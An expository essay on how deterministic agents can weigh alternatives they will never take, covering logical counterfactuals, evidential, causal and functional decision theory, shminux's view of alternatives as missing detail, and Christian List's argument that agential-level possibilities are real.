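# Coarse-grained models and counterfactual choice in deterministic agents

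## Deterministic agents and coarse-grained models

A deterministic agent is an agent whose complete state and input fix its action. For example, a chess program with no random element always plays the same move when given the same position and memory. If the laws of nature are deterministic, people are deterministic agents too. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, seems to require more than one option, but a deterministic agent has only one. The usual method is to list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the one with the best expected result. A deterministic agent using this method must work out what would happen after several actions when only one of them can occur.

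One response is that the agent has alternatives under a less detailed description of it. A forecaster who knows only today's pressure and temperature can treat both rain and sunshine as possible, even if the full state of the atmosphere already determines which will happen. Perhaps an agent's options are possible in the same sense, though it is a separate question whether that is enough for the agent to choose between them.

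### The puzzle

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) divide the problem into two parts. The first is to identify which actions the agent "could have taken". The second is to determine what the world would be like if the agent took one of those actions that it does not in fact take. They set the first part aside and focus on the second, for which they think no satisfactory theory exists.

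The difficulty is especially clear with computer programs, because what a program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare it to a sum. There is no possible world in which the program gives a different output on that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. So the question "what if it had output something else?" starts from a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. Robert Stalnaker's analysis of "if" sentences has a similar problem. It counts "if A were so, B would be so" as true when B holds in the nearest possible world where A holds, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, it also counts the sentence as true when A holds in no world at all. "If the program had answered *right*, its owner would have gained a million"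 and "If the program had answered *right*, its owner would have lost a million" are then both true, so the analysis can't guide a choice.

Conditional probabilities have a similar problem. The probability of B given A is P(B and A) divided by P(A), which is undefined for an agent that is certain it will not do A, because P(A) is then zero.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited email exchange, MIRI researcher Nate Soares accepts that a deterministic algorithm working out what it should do "must imagine some impossibilities". He doesn't consider this a defect, and says the open question is "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine". A programmer writes a loop that predicts an outcome for each action and returns the best action, so that a bad output would contradict the code. The program has to consider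 the bad outputs in order to exclude them. This seems right as an account of why an agent considers actions it will never take, but it doesn't explain how to fill in the rest of the impossible world, which the main decision theories disagree about.

### A machine with two settings

A very small machine is enough to fix the vocabulary. It drops a ball into a left-hand or a right-hand tray. Inside the case is a component with two settings, s₁ and s₂, and the machine follows a fixed rule f:

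f(s₁) = left
f(s₂) = right

An observer who can read the component knows which tray the ball will land in before it falls. If the observer sees only the closed case, both settings look the same and are recorded as "ready", so in that observer's model the ball may go left or right. The machine is still deterministic, and the model allows both outcomes only because it merges two states that the first observer distinguishes.

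The second observer is using a *coarse-grained model*, which treats many detailed states as one. Other writers call such a model low-resolution or abstract. The detailed states that count as a given coarse state are its *realisers*, so the settings s₁ and s₂ are the realisers of "ready". Actions have realisers too. The ball can land in the left tray at many slightly different speeds and angles, and each of those landings is a realiser of "left".

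Suppose the component stands at s₁ and the ball goes left. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would be true if something false were true, and two counterfactuals are easy to confuse here. The first is "If the component had stood at s₂, the ball would have gone right", which is consistent and true under the rule. The second is about what would have followed if the ball had gone right with the component still at s₁ and the rule unchanged. Then f(s₁) would have to be both left and right. This is a *logical counterfactual*, one whose "if" part contradicts logic or mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the word "counterpossible" for the same thing. The phrase "if the machine had sent the ball right" could express either counterfactual, and the coarse vocabulary has no way to distinguish them.

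People seem to reason sensibly about some logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it were true, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and that conditional would still seem correct after a proof that P and NP differ. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and infer that the obstacle is "technical rather than philosophical". The comparison is weaker for an agent that already knows what it will do, because a mathematician working from an open conjecture does not yet know whether the conjecture or its negation is contradictory.

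### Interventions

Causal models let us vary an action without contradicting anything in the model. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. Low air pressure pushes down a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so one arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. An *intervention* on the needle, also called surgery, cuts the arrow from pressure, sets the needle by hand and updates whatever the needle affects by following its outgoing arrows. No arrow runs from needle to storm, so the chance of a storm doesn't change, whereas someone who only *sees* a low needle should expect bad weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this calculus, writes the intervention as do(needle = low).

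In a decision problem, the intervention sets the node for the agent's action. In the ball machine, do(right) replaces the equation "tray = f(setting)" with "tray = right" and leaves the setting at s₁. This creates no contradiction because the tray no longer has to equal f(s₁).

Drawing the diagram already requires some coarse-graining, because a sufficiently accurate description of an agent contains transistors or neurons and no single item called "the action". Soares and Fallenstein observe that the modeller has to lower the resolution until the action becomes one node. They add that this gets hard when the boundary between agent and environment is unclear, for instance when a program spreads itself over several computers.

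### Three decision theories and the idea of a policy

The three theories that matter here all tell an agent to maximise expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and pick the act with the highest total. They differ over which probabilities to use. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act:

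EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Wᵢ | A) × U(A and Wᵢ)

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In Pearl's notation:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Wᵢ | do(A)) × U(A and Wᵢ)

Here W₁, W₂ and so on are the mutually exclusive ways the rest of the world might be, and U is the value of doing A in each. Philosophers have written CDT in several other forms, some using Stalnaker's conditionals instead of do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the forms agree whenever a case meets their background assumptions.

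The two theories also agree most of the time. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without it; failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without it. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The causal probabilities are the same because studying raises her chance of passing.

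Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Schwarz uses a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking adds 1 to the value of any outcome and cancer subtracts 10. Suppose also that the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The evidential totals are −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so a follower of EDT quits. Under CDT, the probability of cancer is some number c whatever the person does. Smoking then totals 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so a follower of CDT smokes. The most famous case of disagreement is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

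*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, moves the intervention to a different node. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. Write F(x) for the output of that function on input x:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Wᵢ | do(F(x) = A)) × U(A and Wᵢ)

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine the sum having a different answer, it would be odd to imagine only one display changing. If both calculators also happen to be pink, we can easily imagine one being a different colour while the other stays pink. When an agent following FDT imagines making a different choice, it keeps correlations like the one between the answers and drops those like the shared colour.

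A drawback of FDT is that it relies on a logical counterfactual, since F(x) has only one value and the agent must consider what would follow if it had another. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a diagram showing what depends on F(x), and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to construct one in general. FDT has also been poorly received in academic philosophy. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and argues that the theory is wrong.

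A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. "Take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and an agent with two possible observations and two actions has four policies to choose from. Following the best policy usually leads to the same act as waiting for the observation and then picking the best act. The acts can differ when somebody else responds to what the agent *would* do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer with a computer virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release the virus only if sure of being paid. Once it is released, paying costs the agent less than refusing. But if the blackmailer predicts correctly, an agent whose policy is to refuse will never have the virus released against it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent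 compares policies.

### Two questions about a coarse model

A coarse model can contain alternatives without giving the agent information about what would follow from each action.

The first test is not hard to pass, but merging states does not guarantee a pass. If both settings had sent the ball left, "ready" would allow only left. Yudkowsky's essay *Possibility and Could-ness* describes a simple planning program that labels its basic actions "reachable" before it begins to search, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. The program can be fully deterministic and still have a table that lists several reachable actions. An action can be labeled reachable even if the outcome listed beside it is wrong.

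A change to the ball machine shows how the second test can fail. Suppose the component reaches setting s₂ only when a cosmic ray damages the machine, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The left tray pays $1, the right tray pays $100, and a damaged machine needs $1,000 of repairs. These payoffs come from a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. The coarse model still allows both trays. Conditioning on "left" implies that the machine is undamaged and the owner gains $1, while conditioning on "right" implies that it is damaged and the owner loses $900. With interventions, the chance of damage stays at one in a million either way, so the expected gains are $0.999 for left and $99.999 for right.

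Each pair of figures is useful for a different question. An owner who finds the ball in the right tray should call a repairer. But if the machine is using this model to choose a tray, the repair bill is no reason to avoid the right one, because sending the ball right does not cause a cosmic ray. A machine that conditions will take the $1, which preserves the correlation between going right and being hit that deterred it. A machine that intervenes takes the $100 without being hit, so, as Soares remarks, the description of the problem was false of that machine all along. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make the general point that some uncertainty about its own action gives an agent well-defined alternatives but does not ensure that they are reasonable.

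Switching from conditioning to intervention helps only when the model still contains the details that matter. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that might overheat because some actions take more computation than others. A model that omits the transistors and represents the action as a single node may have no variable for heat, so do(A) gives the same forecast for a small calculation as for one that burns out the processor. They think a diagram could probably capture such a case, though they do not yet see how. Whoever draws the diagram could add a node for temperature, but only if they already know that temperature matters.

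## A car at a junction: alternatives as missing detail

A car approaches a junction. From an aeroplane, the road looks like a single strip that forks, and the car seems able to turn either way. A closer view shows lanes with a divider between them, and the car is in a lane that leads only to the right. It could go left only by jumping the divider.

The LessWrong forum user shminux uses this picture to explain logical counterfactuals. On this view, they are how a choice appears in a model that leaves out detail, and the apparent contradiction disappears when the model includes the lanes.

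### From one road to several lanes

People who regret a choice say "I knew better than to do X, and should have done Y", and they imagine being the same person in the same circumstances and acting differently. A deterministic agent could not have acted differently in the same circumstances. So shminux asks instead what small difference in the agent's algorithm or input would have led to the other action, a question that has a consistent answer.

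Changing one line of a program makes it a different program, and the same program may give a different output on a different input. Both cases are consistent with mathematics, so worlds that contain them are as logically possible as the actual one. For the ball machine, the different input would be the setting s₂, and the different program would be some rule other than f.

Other writers have made similar proposals. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". The latter supposition is contingent, since some possible agents do choose A. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, later argued in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that if a robot had acted differently, its source code would have been different.

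The resulting advice is to look more closely at the agent and find out what its algorithm is, what hardware it runs on and which inputs were invisible from high up. A left turn by a car in the right-hand lane is then just a physically unlikely event, and the observer can treat uncertainty about it like any other physical uncertainty. According to shminux, working out how a thrown die will land is the same kind of problem as working out a distant digit of pi, although the die requires cameras and physics software while the digit requires only a computer.

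For choosing, though, physical events differ from mathematical facts. A causal model specifies what to hold fixed for a physical event such as the movement of a barometer's needle. A participant in the discussion of *counterfactuals thick and thin* points out that nobody has anything comparable for mathematical facts. The best available tool is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. It gives only a joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of truth values. From that we can work out what to expect on *learning* that a digit is 7, but not what would have been different if it had been 7.

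An agent also has trouble modelling itself in full detail. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* gives a short proof that no subroutine can tell every algorithm its own choice in advance. If one did, somebody could build an algorithm that calls the subroutine and then does something other than what it predicts. The proof leaves open whether some agents can predict themselves, but it helps explain why an agent that can read all of its own code may still see several open options while it is deciding.

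### Three objections

One commenter objected that if the world is deterministic, the past fixed the input too, so a different input is just as impossible as a different output. In reply, shminux said that an input can be invisible at low resolution without being impossible. Another commenter explained that they disagreed because "possible" depends on which alternative worlds a question allows. If every allowed world must contain the same algorithm with the same input, none contains a different output, but some do if only the algorithm has to stay the same.

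This answers the logical part of the objection, because supposing a different input contradicts what happened, but not arithmetic. It doesn't explain why a question about *choice* should let the input vary. There are also cases in which no detail is missing. One commenter described a program that receives another program's full source code and tries to prove what that program will do. During the proof, it may have to assume an output that turns out to be impossible.

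The same objector added that people reason counterfactually without zooming in, and that we should look for mathematics that allows this. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* gives a supporting example. When a current source pushes 1 milliamp through a resistor, an engineer says the current causes a drop of 1 volt. If a voltage source replaces the current source, it is natural to say the voltage causes the current. The resistor is the same in both circuits, so examining it more closely wouldn't settle which quantity to vary. The essay quotes the conclusion that forcing people to use only physics-based causal models would handicap them. Similarly, a driver doesn't need to know the state of every neuron to wonder how long the other road would have taken.

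If alternatives are missing detail, they exist only in the mind of someone who lacks that detail, and shminux accepts this, calling a counterfactual a low-resolution map that people mistake for the territory. A critic raised the third objection, that showing some counterfactuals come from limited information doesn't show that they all do. If physics is indeterministic, an event really might have gone otherwise, however much anyone knows. In response, shminux said that physics doesn't support the idea of events without causes, and the critic answered that this is an open question that nobody can settle by reasoning alone.

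The critic is right about the logic, but the point does little to help an agent choose. Indeterminism elsewhere gives a deterministic agent no alternatives. Even if a random event inside an agent could decide its choice either way, the agent would still need to know which option was better.

*sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* turns the ignorance view into a test, under which a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent only if it is consistent with what the agent knows. An agent that already knows its action therefore has no valid alternatives. Chris Leong, who regards his view as similar to shminux's, responds to this problem by having the agent erase some of what it knows.

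### Deciding as finding out

In a companion post, *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), shminux concludes more broadly that if physics determines what an agent does, at least up to chance, then deciding is the experience of learning which possible world is the actual one, rather than picking one world out of several. The post compares the agent to a passenger who turns a fake steering wheel, sees the car follow the road, and feels as if they are driving.

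One commenter replied that cars have real steering wheels, which real drivers use. When a driverless car crashes, people ask what it detected and decided, and nobody thinks the car being a machine makes the question confused. This seems right, and little in the post's practical method depends on the passenger image. The method is to list the possible worlds, write down the agent's utility in each, weight the utilities by probability, and see which kind of agent does best.

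The post applies the method to a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares called XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on receiving a letter that asks for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

- there are no termites and she will pay;
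- there are termites and she will not pay.

Let p be the probability of termites. There are four worlds:

| | Termites (p) | No termites (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The expected values are:

EU(would pay) = −1,000,000p − 1,000(1 − p)
EU(would refuse) = −1,000,000p

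Refusing lowers the expected loss by $1,000(1 − p), where p is the chance of termites. If p is 10%, a homeowner who would pay expects to lose $100,900, and one who would refuse expects to lose $100,000.

Nate Soares works through the same problem in the MIRI exchange and gets the same totals, but his reasoning includes an impossible case. A homeowner who will refuse can't be in a house that has a letter and no termites. Soares still wants her to reason, after she receives the letter, as if she might be in that house and as if her refusal would make the situation contradictory. Every world in shminux's table is consistent, which is an advantage of the method.

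However, the answer depends on which worlds the table includes. As the post points out, it is easy to forget the world in which a homeowner who would pay has termites and gets no letter. Suppose she reasonably leaves out both worlds without a letter because she is holding one. Paying then goes with a loss of $1,000 and refusing with a loss of $1,000,000, so she should pay. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) reasons this way, and Soares's correspondent also thought paying was best once the letter had come. The method recommends refusing only if the table includes worlds that the letter has already ruled out, and in that case it is comparing policies.

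### Who writes the list

Taylor pressed this point in the comments. Anyone can fill in the table if a problem includes a function from the agent's policy to the outcome, as the termite problem does, but real situations rarely come with one. She asked how to construct the world in which "I am the type of person" who acts one way and the world in which I am the other type. In reply, shminux said that both are possible worlds and that you learn which one you live in by watching yourself work through the problem. Taylor answered that nobody has formally specified a procedure for enumerating the worlds, and that one would be very useful for decision theory.

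The post's treatment of smoking shows why this matters. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion replaces the gene. People with the lesion get a fatal cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The post lists eight worlds and concludes that smoking is better. Commenters found that it assigned no value to survival for people without the lesion, and that its probabilities didn't add up to 1.

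Correcting the arithmetic doesn't settle how common the lesion is among the worlds where the agent smokes. If it is equally common whether she smokes or not, smoking comes out ahead by $1,000, the value she gets from enjoying it. If every smoker has the lesion and no abstainer does, smoking is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000 and abstaining is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. One commenter said the core of the problem is that the lesion's probability doesn't depend on smoking. That is the causal theorist's answer, and the list of worlds has to include that assumption before anyone counts them.

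Taylor also described a bet on the thousandth digit of pi. A predictor rewards an agent if the digit is even, provided that the agent would have paid if it were odd. The agent has already learned that the digit is odd and must decide whether to pay. No missing detail could make the digit even, and Taylor asked how the agent could reason as a more ignorant version of itself without working out the digit again. The problem was trivial to shminux, because an agent that doesn't pay has more utility. But that answer includes only the worlds that the agent's knowledge leaves open, while the table for the termite letter also included worlds that the agent's knowledge ruled out.

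The post also claims that listing worlds avoids the problem of predictors that are "unfair" to a particular decision theory. A commenter called dxu offered a counterexample in which a predictor studies an agent A that lists worlds, then offers $1,000,000 to anyone who presses a different button from the one A would press. A always gets nothing, while an agent that picks at random wins half the time. shminux replied that the winning world was never possible for A, which is true but means that the method does not protect A from such a predictor.

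Eventually shminux said that the post was not proposing a decision theory, just observing which worlds have what utility for a given observer. Taylor replied that she was looking for algorithms that make good decisions. shminux's description is hard to reconcile with the post, which says that its model "lets us make better decisions".

### Two levels of description

Taylor then suggested a way to keep both the lanes and the fork. Let L be the set of detailed states and t the rule that takes each detailed state to the next one. Let H be the set of coarse states. For each coarse state h, let T(h) be the set of coarse states that may come next. Finally, let f(l) be the coarse state to which a detailed state l belongs. The two descriptions are compatible if, for every l in L:

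f(t(l)) ∈ T(f(l))

This means the coarse model must allow every outcome the detailed rule produces. For the junction, L contains every exact position of the car and state of the driver, and H contains "approaching", "gone left" and "gone right". Cars in one lane go left and cars in the other go right, so T(approaching) must contain both outcomes, even though each car has only one.

Taylor was comfortable saying that coarse states are "real" in an important sense when the levels fit together like this, and that one coarse state can cause another. shminux agreed after replacing "true" with "useful". Physicists likewise don't track the molecules when they say that compressing a gas heats it, and decision theory could be a similar approximate theory. Both Taylor and shminux rejected the idea that one detailed state could lead to several coarse outcomes. The philosopher Christian List makes a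 stronger claim, that the alternatives at the coarse level are real possibilities.

Compatibility is a weak condition. A coarse model in which anything can follow anything always meets it, although such a model allows an approaching car to turn into a boat. Even an accurate T shows only that some approaching cars go left, not what would have happened if this car had gone left.

### Which difference to imagine

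Suppose a driverless car's program sends it right unless it receives a traffic report that the right-hand road is closed. Today the road is open, the car goes right, and the trip takes 20 minutes. The left-hand road takes 15 minutes when it is quiet and 40 when a closure diverts everyone onto it. How long would the trip have taken if the car had gone left?

If we change the car's input to a report that the right-hand road is closed, and that report is accurate, the left-hand road is full and the trip takes 40 minutes. If we change only this car's program and leave the report unchanged, the trip takes 15 minutes. If we change the program in every car that runs it, the left-hand road may fill up again. All three stories are consistent, and in each the car goes left because of a detail that isn't visible from the aeroplane.

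So shminux's account explains well why the car seems to have two options, and why talk of the other one needn't be contradictory. But the program's designer can't use it to decide which of these figures to compare with 20 minutes. Choosing the alternative that differs least from what happened doesn't help much, since changing one traffic report may well be a smaller change than rewriting a program, and it gives the figure least relevant to whether this car should have turned left today. Adding more detail doesn't help either, because a complete description would include an open road, a program that outputs "right" and a car in the right-hand lane, but not the 15 minutes.

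The same difficulty arises for people. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz considers someone who will choose B because she has every reason to, and asks what her motives are in the worlds where she chooses A. She might have learned something that makes A attractive, she might want different things, or she might have chosen A by mistake. A could turn out differently in each case.

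## A person who could have acted otherwise: possibility at the level of psychology

A woman in a café hesitates between tea and coffee, then orders tea. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, Christian List (2011) argues that even if physics is deterministic, both orders can be possible for someone with exactly the same beliefs, desires and surroundings. In his view, we can explain how she could have ordered coffee without supposing that she wanted something else or had heard that the tea was stale.

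Many philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism make a weaker claim. They read "she could have ordered coffee" as "she would have ordered coffee if she had tried", which can be true in a deterministic world. List objects that the second sentence could be true even of someone with a deep obsession who might never be able to try ordering anything but tea. He also adapts a logical test from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose that the woman does not try to order coffee, and that she can't order it unless she tries. It follows that she can't order coffee, but not that she would have failed if she had tried, so the two sentences differ in meaning. List therefore requires that ordering coffee was possible outright, not just on the condition that she tried.

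### Histories at two levels

List's model treats the world as a system that moves through states over time. Let S be the set of possible physical states, each of which specifies everything physical at one moment. A physical history h is a path through S, a function that assigns a state h(t) to each time t. The laws of physics pick out a set Ω of possible histories. Write hₜ for the part of h up to time t. Determinism holds if, for all histories h and h′ in Ω and every time t:

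if hₜ = h′ₜ, then h = h′

Determinism means that any two histories that are the same up to some time stay the same forever, while indeterminism means that some such pair later diverges.

A map σ takes each physical state to an *agential state*, which is the state of the people and their large-scale surroundings as described by a theory of human behaviour. (Taylor's function f plays the same role in the example of the car at the junction.) List assumes that agential states have two properties. *Supervenience* means that the agential state can't differ unless the physical state does. *Multiple realisability* means that different physical states can realise the same agential state. For example, a person's molecules could be arranged in many ways while the person wants tea. Applying σ to each state in a physical history gives an agential history.

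Suppose that the café has only three possible physical histories, a, b and c:

| Physical history | 9:00 | 9:01 | 9:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, a₃ | Settled on tea | Settled on tea | Orders tea |
| b₁, b₂, b₃ | Undecided | Undecided | Orders tea |
| c₁, c₂, c₃ | Undecided | Undecided | Orders coffee |

The physical level is deterministic because the nine physical states are all different, so no two physical histories ever agree and then diverge. But σ merges b₁ with c₁ and b₂ with c₂, so the agential histories that come from b and c are identical through 9:01 and diverge at 9:02. The agential level is therefore indeterministic.

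List defines possibility in the same way at both levels. One history is *accessible* from another at time t if they agree up to t, and an event is possible at t if it happens in some accessible history. At 9:01 in history b, only b itself is physically accessible, so ordering coffee is physically impossible. Two agential histories are accessible, and she orders coffee in one of them, so ordering coffee is *agentially possible*. In history a she has no alternative at either level, because σ doesn't merge its states with those of b or c.

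### Why List counts these possibilities as real

On shminux's view, the coffee would be possible only in the mind of someone who doesn't know whether the woman is in b₂ or c₂. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, argues that it is more than that. His argument has two premises:

- Our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as choosing among several possible actions, and this depiction is indispensable and compatible with the rest of science.
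- If our best explanations of something can't do without a property, and the property is compatible with the rest of science, we are entitled, at least provisionally, to take it as real.

Physicists believe in particles and fields for the same kind of reason. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics either, and nobody concludes that it is unreal. List also describes two taxi drivers who take him to different stations on different days. Explaining what the trips have in common would be extremely hard in terms of neurons, but it is easy if we say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

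Decision theory and game theory, which List regards as the basis of our best theories of behaviour, give each agent a set of options. Adding or removing an option can change what these theories predict, even when the agent would never choose that option. List finds this hard to understand unless the agent could, in some sense, have chosen the option.

A critic could reply that the theories need only options that the agent *believes* are open. List answers that decision theorists already distinguish the available options from the "consideration set", the smaller group that the agent considers. That is a fair point about how theorists talk, but it doesn't show that more than one available option could have happened. An economist could distinguish a chess program's twenty legal moves from the few it examines, while knowing that the program is deterministic. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy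 Compatibilism*, likewise think that these sciences require only possibilities that the evidence leaves open.

List has a more direct answer to the charge that agential possibility is ignorance. Pointing out that the physical state settles the order only restates physical determinism, which List accepts. Agential indeterminism means that the *agential* state doesn't settle the order, and this is true however much anyone knows about molecules. He adds that there may be no lowest level to appeal to. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

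Ordinary speech gives List some support. The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, which speakers often leave unstated. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but not in view of the price. When people ask whether Brutus could have spared Caesar, List thinks they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the full physical history of the world. Other compatibilists can use this sort of flexibility too. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks philosophers still underrate it as a defence of compatibilism, but calls List's agent-level approach "questionable".

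### Possible acts and reasonable acts

The philosopher Alfred Mele has objected that if both orders fit the woman's whole psychological state, it may seem to be luck that she ordered tea. List replies by distinguishing what is possible for a person from what the person can endorse. Martin Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but only refusing fitted his convictions. List accepts that people generally could not have acted otherwise *with endorsement*.

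List supports the claim that human choices branch by noting that theories of behaviour allow for weakness of will, so beliefs and preferences don't fix what a person does. But the ideal agents that decision theorists study have no weakness of will. If such an agent's agential state includes its beliefs, preferences and decision rule, and one act comes out best, then the state fixes the act and the agential histories don't branch. The same is true of a program described by its code and input. List says that determinism at the psychological level would rule out free will, though he thinks it unlikely in humans because genes and upbringing only change the probabilities of what people do. His model therefore gives alternatives to Luther but not to an agent that reliably does what it judges best, unless the description leaves out some of what makes the agent do so.

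### Holding the physical past fixed

Most of List's critics accept that the agential histories branch but deny that the branches are open to the woman, because she is in one particular physical state. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, makes this argument with a probabilistic model that has the same structure as the café example. If histories a, b and c have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the probability that the woman is undecided is 0.8, because she is undecided in b and c. Given that she is undecided, the probability of tea is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and that of coffee is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so both seem possible.

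But Gebharter says that the world is actually in one physical state. If that state is b₁, history b should have probability 1 and the others 0. The probability of tea is then 1, and only one agential history remains. Only one also remains if the state is a₁ or c₁. In Gebharter's view, the intermediate probabilities represent what the woman doesn't know, so they could explain why she *feels* free but not show that she is.

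The calculation is correct, but it depends on the actual physical state, which List's definition of agential possibility leaves out. List also does not think that probabilities between 0 and 1 have to represent ignorance. He compares them to the probabilities of statistical mechanics, which he thinks can describe real chances at a higher level even when every particle follows deterministic laws. So Gebharter needs a further reason to hold the physical state fixed when asking what the woman can do.

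Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument starts from the premise that nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, he argues, the past and the laws together entail everything that people do, so nobody has any choice about that either. List (2015), in *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, calls this a category mistake, because it mixes the physical level with the level of agents and their actions.

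Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, rebuilds the argument to meet this charge. Let P be the initial physical state of the universe, L the laws of physics, M the map from physical to agential states, and A the fact that the woman orders tea. Let N(p) mean that p is true in everything agentially accessible to her. Then:

N(if P, L and M, then A)
N(P), N(L) and N(M)
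Therefore N(A)

The first line follows from determinism and supervenience. Birch defines a "world" as a physical history paired with an agential one, so that N can apply to physical facts as well as actions. He then adds a bridging principle that makes a world agentially accessible only if both its agential history is agentially accessible and its physical history is physically accessible. In history b at 9:01, the only physically accessible history is b, so no accessible world contains the coffee.

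Birch also objects that List's definition of agential accessibility presupposes compatibilism, because it lets only the agential past limit what a person can do. That seems right, but the bridging principle presupposes incompatibilism just as directly. Birch expects List to call the principle a "dramatic redefinition" of the agential "can". He replies that people already apply "can" to physical events, as in "I cannot stop a virus mutating", but concedes that a compatibilist could reject the principle.

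Cyr and Gilley also reject the charge of a category mistake. It makes sense to say that nobody has a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge, or an electron in a particle collider. A critic can also state the consequence argument entirely in physical terms, then use supervenience to extend the conclusion to actions. Cyr and Gilley conclude that List must give up either the fixity of the past or the fixity of the laws. Traditional compatibilists do this openly and accept that it is counterintuitive, but Cyr and Gilley argue that List does it without saying so or giving a reason.

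Their analogy is a video game in which the player seems able to reach either of two later states. The current state of the code leads to only one of them, although different code could have produced the same scene and led to the other. A player who discovered this would be right to think the other state was never available. The analogy is persuasive partly because what the player wants makes no difference to the code. The woman's hesitation is different, because the same physical process realises it and produces her order.

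In *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (2024), Sekatskaya and Gebharter accept the collapse argument and try to repair List's view. Instead of holding the whole past fixed, they adopt a weaker principle, "Supervenient Fixity", which holds fixed the laws and the agential past but not the physical past. Histories b and c share an agential past, so both are open to the woman at 9:01. On this version, "she could have ordered coffee" is true because she would have done so if the physical past had differed in a particular way. They regard this as an unusually strict form of classical compatibilism, because most classical compatibilists also let some of the person's psychology vary.

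List wants something stronger, and in *Mechanical Choices* he still distances himself from classical compatibilism (List 2023). The repair does make clear what his model has to leave open. Cyr and Gilley would count a new and principled reason for leaving the past open as progress. Psychology leaves out the physical past, which is a start, but a science can omit a factor because it is hard to measure, even if that factor limits what people can do.

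### Getting from one history to the other

Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022), in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that the model is consistent but deny that this establishes compatibilism. They ask what it means for the coffee to be possible for the woman. If it means that she can't tell b₂ from c₂, her freedom is an illusion. If it means that she can bring the coffee about, she has to get from b₂ to c₃, the only physical state in which she orders it. She could do that by making b₂ lead to c₃ against the laws, by giving c₃ a different past, or by jumping from history b to history c, but none of these is a credible human ability.

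Compatibilists who give up the fixity of the past can answer that if the woman had ordered coffee, the past would have been different all along, so she would not have needed to jump from history b to another history. Cyr and Gilley explain this answer but do not endorse it. List can use it only if he accepts that the alternative has a different physical past.

Galeazzi and Rendsvig add that List's model lacks *actual* indeterminism, which they define as two actual agential histories that agree up to a time and then diverge. This definition is too demanding because they also assume that exactly one agential state is actual at each time, which rules out two actual histories even if physics is indeterministic. Their more useful point is that nobody has written down the map σ. They compare the debate to asking whether a Danish sentence is consistent with an Italian one without a translation,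 and conclude that neither compatibilism nor incompatibilism is currently well founded.

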